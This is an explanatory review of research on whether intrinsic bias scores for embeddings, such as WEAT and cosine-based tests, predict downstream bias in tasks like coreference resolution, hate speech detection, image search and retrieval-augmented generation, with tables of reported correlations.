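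They used each version of the embeddings to train a new system for one of two tasks. In coreference resolution, a system works out whom a pronoun refers to, and the bias is the gap in performance between sentences that fit job stereotypes and those that don't. In hate speech detection, the bias is the gap in performance between messages aimed at different groups. They measured gaps in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and in recall (the share of true cases it finds), and compared both with the WEAT effect size, d.

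| Task | Relation between d and the downstream gap |
|---|---|
| Coreference, gender, English | moderate and positive with word2vec, none with FastText |
| Hate speech, gender, English | none overall |
| Hate speech, gender, Spanish | never positive, negative for precision with FastText |
| Hate speech, migrants, Spanish | none overall, with positive and negative trends in a few subsets |

The second row combines two opposite trends. A higher d went with a larger recall gap when the researchers had adjusted the finished vectors, but with a smaller gap when they had adjusted the training text. The same change in d could therefore mean better or worse treatment, depending on which adjustment produced it. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing.

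The untreated embeddings also show that it can be hard to say which system is more biased. With FastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec, trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower. With both embeddings, recall was 6 points lower for hate speech aimed at men.

### The words in the score and the words in the task

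Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used the standard WEAT lists for careers, maths and science, but their coreference task was about physicians and secretaries. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and added a version of WEAT that took its words from the task itself. For coreference, these were the stereotyped jobs in the test sentences, with "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". The table gives the range of rank correlations between d and the downstream gaps:

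| Words used in WEAT | Coreference, word2vec | Coreference, FastText | Hate speech by gender, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lists | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

If the score and the bias it is meant to predict are both roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.9 between them means that the higher-scoring of two embeddings is the more biased one about 86 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.1, this falls to 53 per cent.

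The contrast between the two rows is somewhat exaggerated, because Katô and Miyao changed both the words used to compute WEAT and the words used to alter the bias. They raised and lowered the bias using expanded versions of each row's WEAT lists. For the first row, they moved words about school subjects and careers, which may have had little effect on "physician" or "secretary". For the second, they moved the job words themselves. The high correlations therefore show that a deliberate change to the right words affects both the score and the system, but not that the score could rank two unrelated models that nobody had altered.

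Some embeddings with a low score (a d of about 0) still produced a coreference gap of around 0.1 in F1, which combines precision and recall. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT in place of the downstream test.

They suggest that hate speech is harder to predict because a hateful word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech. The direction of the effect is also less obvious than in coreference. If a system associates African-American English with hatefulness, it will flag more tweets written in it. That catches more of the real hate speech, so recall rises, but it also raises more false alarms, so precision falls. The precision and recall gaps should therefore move in opposite directions, and F1 should barely change. The correlations were small and didn't consistently follow even this pattern.

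The choice of test data also matters for scores that aren't based on cosines. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations* found that a classifier-based score correlated strongly with downstream bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison but computed the score on a different dataset from the task, and r² was 0.025, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16.

### What can remain after a score falls

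A score can also fall while the information behind it stays in the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two debiased models. One was the Google News model after hard debiasing. The other was a version of GloVe trained to put gender into a single coordinate, which users can then drop. Both treatments greatly reduce how far neutral words lean along the he–she direction. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether each word's original lean was still recoverable from its vector:

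| Test | Google News, before and after | GloVe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters | 99.9% and 92.5% correct | 100% and 85.6% correct |
| Predicting the lean of 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 98.3% and 88.9% correct | 98.7% and 96.5% correct |
| Correlation between a job's original lean and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 and 0.61 | 0.82 and 0.79 |

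After treatment, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

In their 2021 preprint, Schröder and colleagues dispute that this is evidence against cosine scores. They argue that the debiasing may have been incomplete, in which case a cosine score computed with other words could still detect the remaining bias. They also argue that the clusters may reflect something other than gender, such as types of work that happen to be stereotyped.

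Both explanations have some support. Gonen and Goldberg ran three WEAT tests on the treated models, using first names in place of words like "he" and "she". All three stereotypes were still significant in both models, so a cosine score could detect them. In support of the second explanation, the most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" and the most male ones "rookie" and "journeyman", so a program could separate many of them by topic. Repeating the test with an unrelated direction, such as the one from "village" to "city", would show how much of the 92.5 per cent is specific to gender.

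But Gonen and Goldberg worry mainly about a CV classifier that learns from biased past decisions and favours men through stereotypical cues, without using an explicitly gendered word. Such a classifier would disadvantage women whether we call those cues gender or topic. This seems a good reply where a system learns from the vectors, because a score near 0 can then be correct about "he" and "she" and still be a poor guide to what the system will do. However, Gonen and Goldberg didn't train a hiring system, so their experiments show only what one could pick up.

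### Models trained on known biases

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, compared these tests with cosine scores. As in their tests of SAME, they retrained BERT on sentences in which occupations had random probabilities of appearing with each group, this time covering religion and ethnicity as well as gender. They used 100 occupations and 16 settings, with five models each. The table shows how well each score correlated with the bias in the training sentences:

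| Score | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size, on sentences | 0.64 | – | – |
| WEAT for several groups | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Direct Bias | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Neighbour test | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Classifier test | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Clustering test | 0.16 | – | – |
| BERT's own choice of missing words | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

For gender, WEAT did as well as having BERT fill in the missing words. But the researchers gave WEAT an advantage by sorting the jobs into its two lists using a noisy version of the training probabilities, information that the Direct Bias didn't have. With four or five groups, none of the cosine scores did well.

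The classifier and clustering tests did badly although they used the same sorted lists as WEAT. This weakens the case for using them to measure how much bias there is, but it doesn't refute Gonen and Goldberg. In ordinary text, a classifier can generalize from one job to another because similar jobs tend to share a stereotype, and random probabilities remove that pattern.

WEAT's per-word associations were also unstable, differing by an average of 136 per cent between models trained on the same biases, compared with 29 per cent for BERT's choices. Many associations were close to 0, which inflates percentages, but their signs also changed frequently.

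Schröder and colleagues caution that their results don't carry over directly to downstream tasks. In the SAME paper, they did use such tasks: biographies labelled by occupation, online comments labelled as toxic or not, and pairs of sentences of which one is more stereotyped. Together, the datasets cover gender, race, religion and age. They tested how often each score, including SAME, picked the more biased of two models, which guessing would get right half the time.

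They also calculated correlations across classes (such as occupations) and individual samples (such as biographies) within a model, and across whole models. The correlations across models were rarely significant, and only these are relevant to choosing a model. A score can correctly identify the jobs for which a classifier treats men and women most differently and still be useless for deciding which of two classifiers is fairer overall. The lack of significance doesn't prove that no relation exists, since comparisons of models usually have few data points. With ten models, for example, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

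### Why the studies disagree

Training for a task can change the embeddings after someone has scored them. When developers fine-tune models like BERT, they usually adjust the whole network, including the embeddings. According to the review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), studies of fine-tuned models tend to find weak links between bias in a model and bias in its decisions, while studies that only prompt a model find stronger ones. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same kind of measure before and after prompting and found that biases carry over. However, fine-tuning can't explain the results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, because they kept the embeddings fixed while training the rest of the system.

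Even with fixed embeddings, the data used to train a system for its task can add further bias. In *ConFit v2* (2025), a study of matching CVs to jobs, adding applicants' gender to the training data widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10 per cent with one training method and 6 per cent with another. Men had written 72 per cent of the CVs for which the researchers knew the applicant's gender. No score computed on the embeddings before this training could have detected the increase.

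If scores can't be compared across models, they could also hide a real relation between bias in the embeddings and behavior. Suppose three models have gender gaps of 4, 6 and 8 points in some task, proportional to their associations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 before crowding. If their vectors are as crowded as those of word2vec, contrastive BERT and BERT respectively, the measured associations are 0.038, 0.037 and 0.014, so the model with the smallest gap has the highest score. Whitening might restore the order, though *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* did not test this. This explanation fits comparisons between different kinds of model better than it fits the 2020 experiments, which compared altered versions of the same embeddings.

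A weak model may also get a low bias score because it represents every association poorly. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) computed association scores for 131 versions of CLIP, a model that places images and text in one vector space. More accurate models had higher effect sizes on the harmless control tests, with correlations of 0.56 for flowers and insects and 0.78 for instruments and weapons. The study measured "downstream performance" as accuracy on 35 image tasks, not equal treatment, so the result doesn't show that the scores predict discrimination.

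Finally, measured downstream bias depends on the test used. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests of model output to ten leading language models and found that the tests ranked the models differently, so no score could match all ten rankings. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) likewise reports that a language model's associations between groups and social status do not reliably predict bias in its decisions. A study that tests a score against one task therefore provides evidence mainly about that task.

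### Systems that use cosines directly

Many search engines turn a query and every document into vectors and return the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine with the query's. Programs that cluster texts or look for near-duplicates often compare vectors in a similar way. A cosine score is most likely to predict what a system does when, as in these cases, there is no further training between the vectors and the result.

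The strongest correlations come from such a case. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2. In one experiment, they calculated an association score for each photograph of a face, measuring how much closer it was to 25 positive words than to 25 negative ones. They then used the photograph to search about 20,000 words for the 500 closest, and averaged how pleasant those words were. Across 114 analyses of this type, the rank correlation between the association score and the search results averaged 0.83.

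The score and the search use the same cosines, so the correlation mostly shows how well 50 words represent 20,000. It was about the same (0.86) for ordinary images of animals, objects and scenes. Each analysis also compared items within one model and, where it involved people, within one group, such as photographs of Black women. Ghate and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that association scores describe search results, but they didn't test whether the model with the higher score discriminates more.

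The size of a cosine gap isn't enough for that comparison, because search depends on the order of the results. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) uses a suitable standard, which is that changing male wording to female in an otherwise identical document should not change its rank for a query like "how to become CEO". Suppose this change lowers a CV's cosine with a job advert by 0.02. A CV in the middle of the ranking falls to the 34th percentile if the competing CVs' cosines have a standard deviation of 0.05, but to the 2nd if their standard deviation is 0.01. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the competing documents' cosines gives a number that predicts the change in rank.

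Recent audits of text-embedding models have not gone that far. Besides comparing biographies, *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* tested whether a sentence was closer to a stereotyped completion than to one that reversed the stereotype. Models fine-tuned by distillation, which trains them to imitate another model's output, favoured the stereotype in some categories. This is better evidence than the average similarities between biographies, because any rise in similarity shared by both completions cancels out. But neither test involves ranking job applicants, so the effect on hiring is still unknown.

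Studies of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents that an embedding model retrieves, measure the final output. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), Kim, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model to favour documents about women to different degrees, and connected 20 of the resulting versions to six language models. The share of women in the answers rose roughly linearly with the share of retrieved documents about women. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found a similar linear relation when the system retrieved two, three or five documents.

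Kim and colleagues measured the embedding model's bias by what it retrieved, not by a cosine score, but still found it hard to predict whether a system would be more or less biased than its parts. On a scale from −1 (only men) to 1 (only women), the embedding model scored −0.25. Adding it to a small Llama model moved the answers from −0.52 to −0.62, but adding it to a larger one moved them from −0.61 to −0.56. Most of the embedding models that brought the answers closest to balance were biased towards women, which offset the language model's bias towards men.
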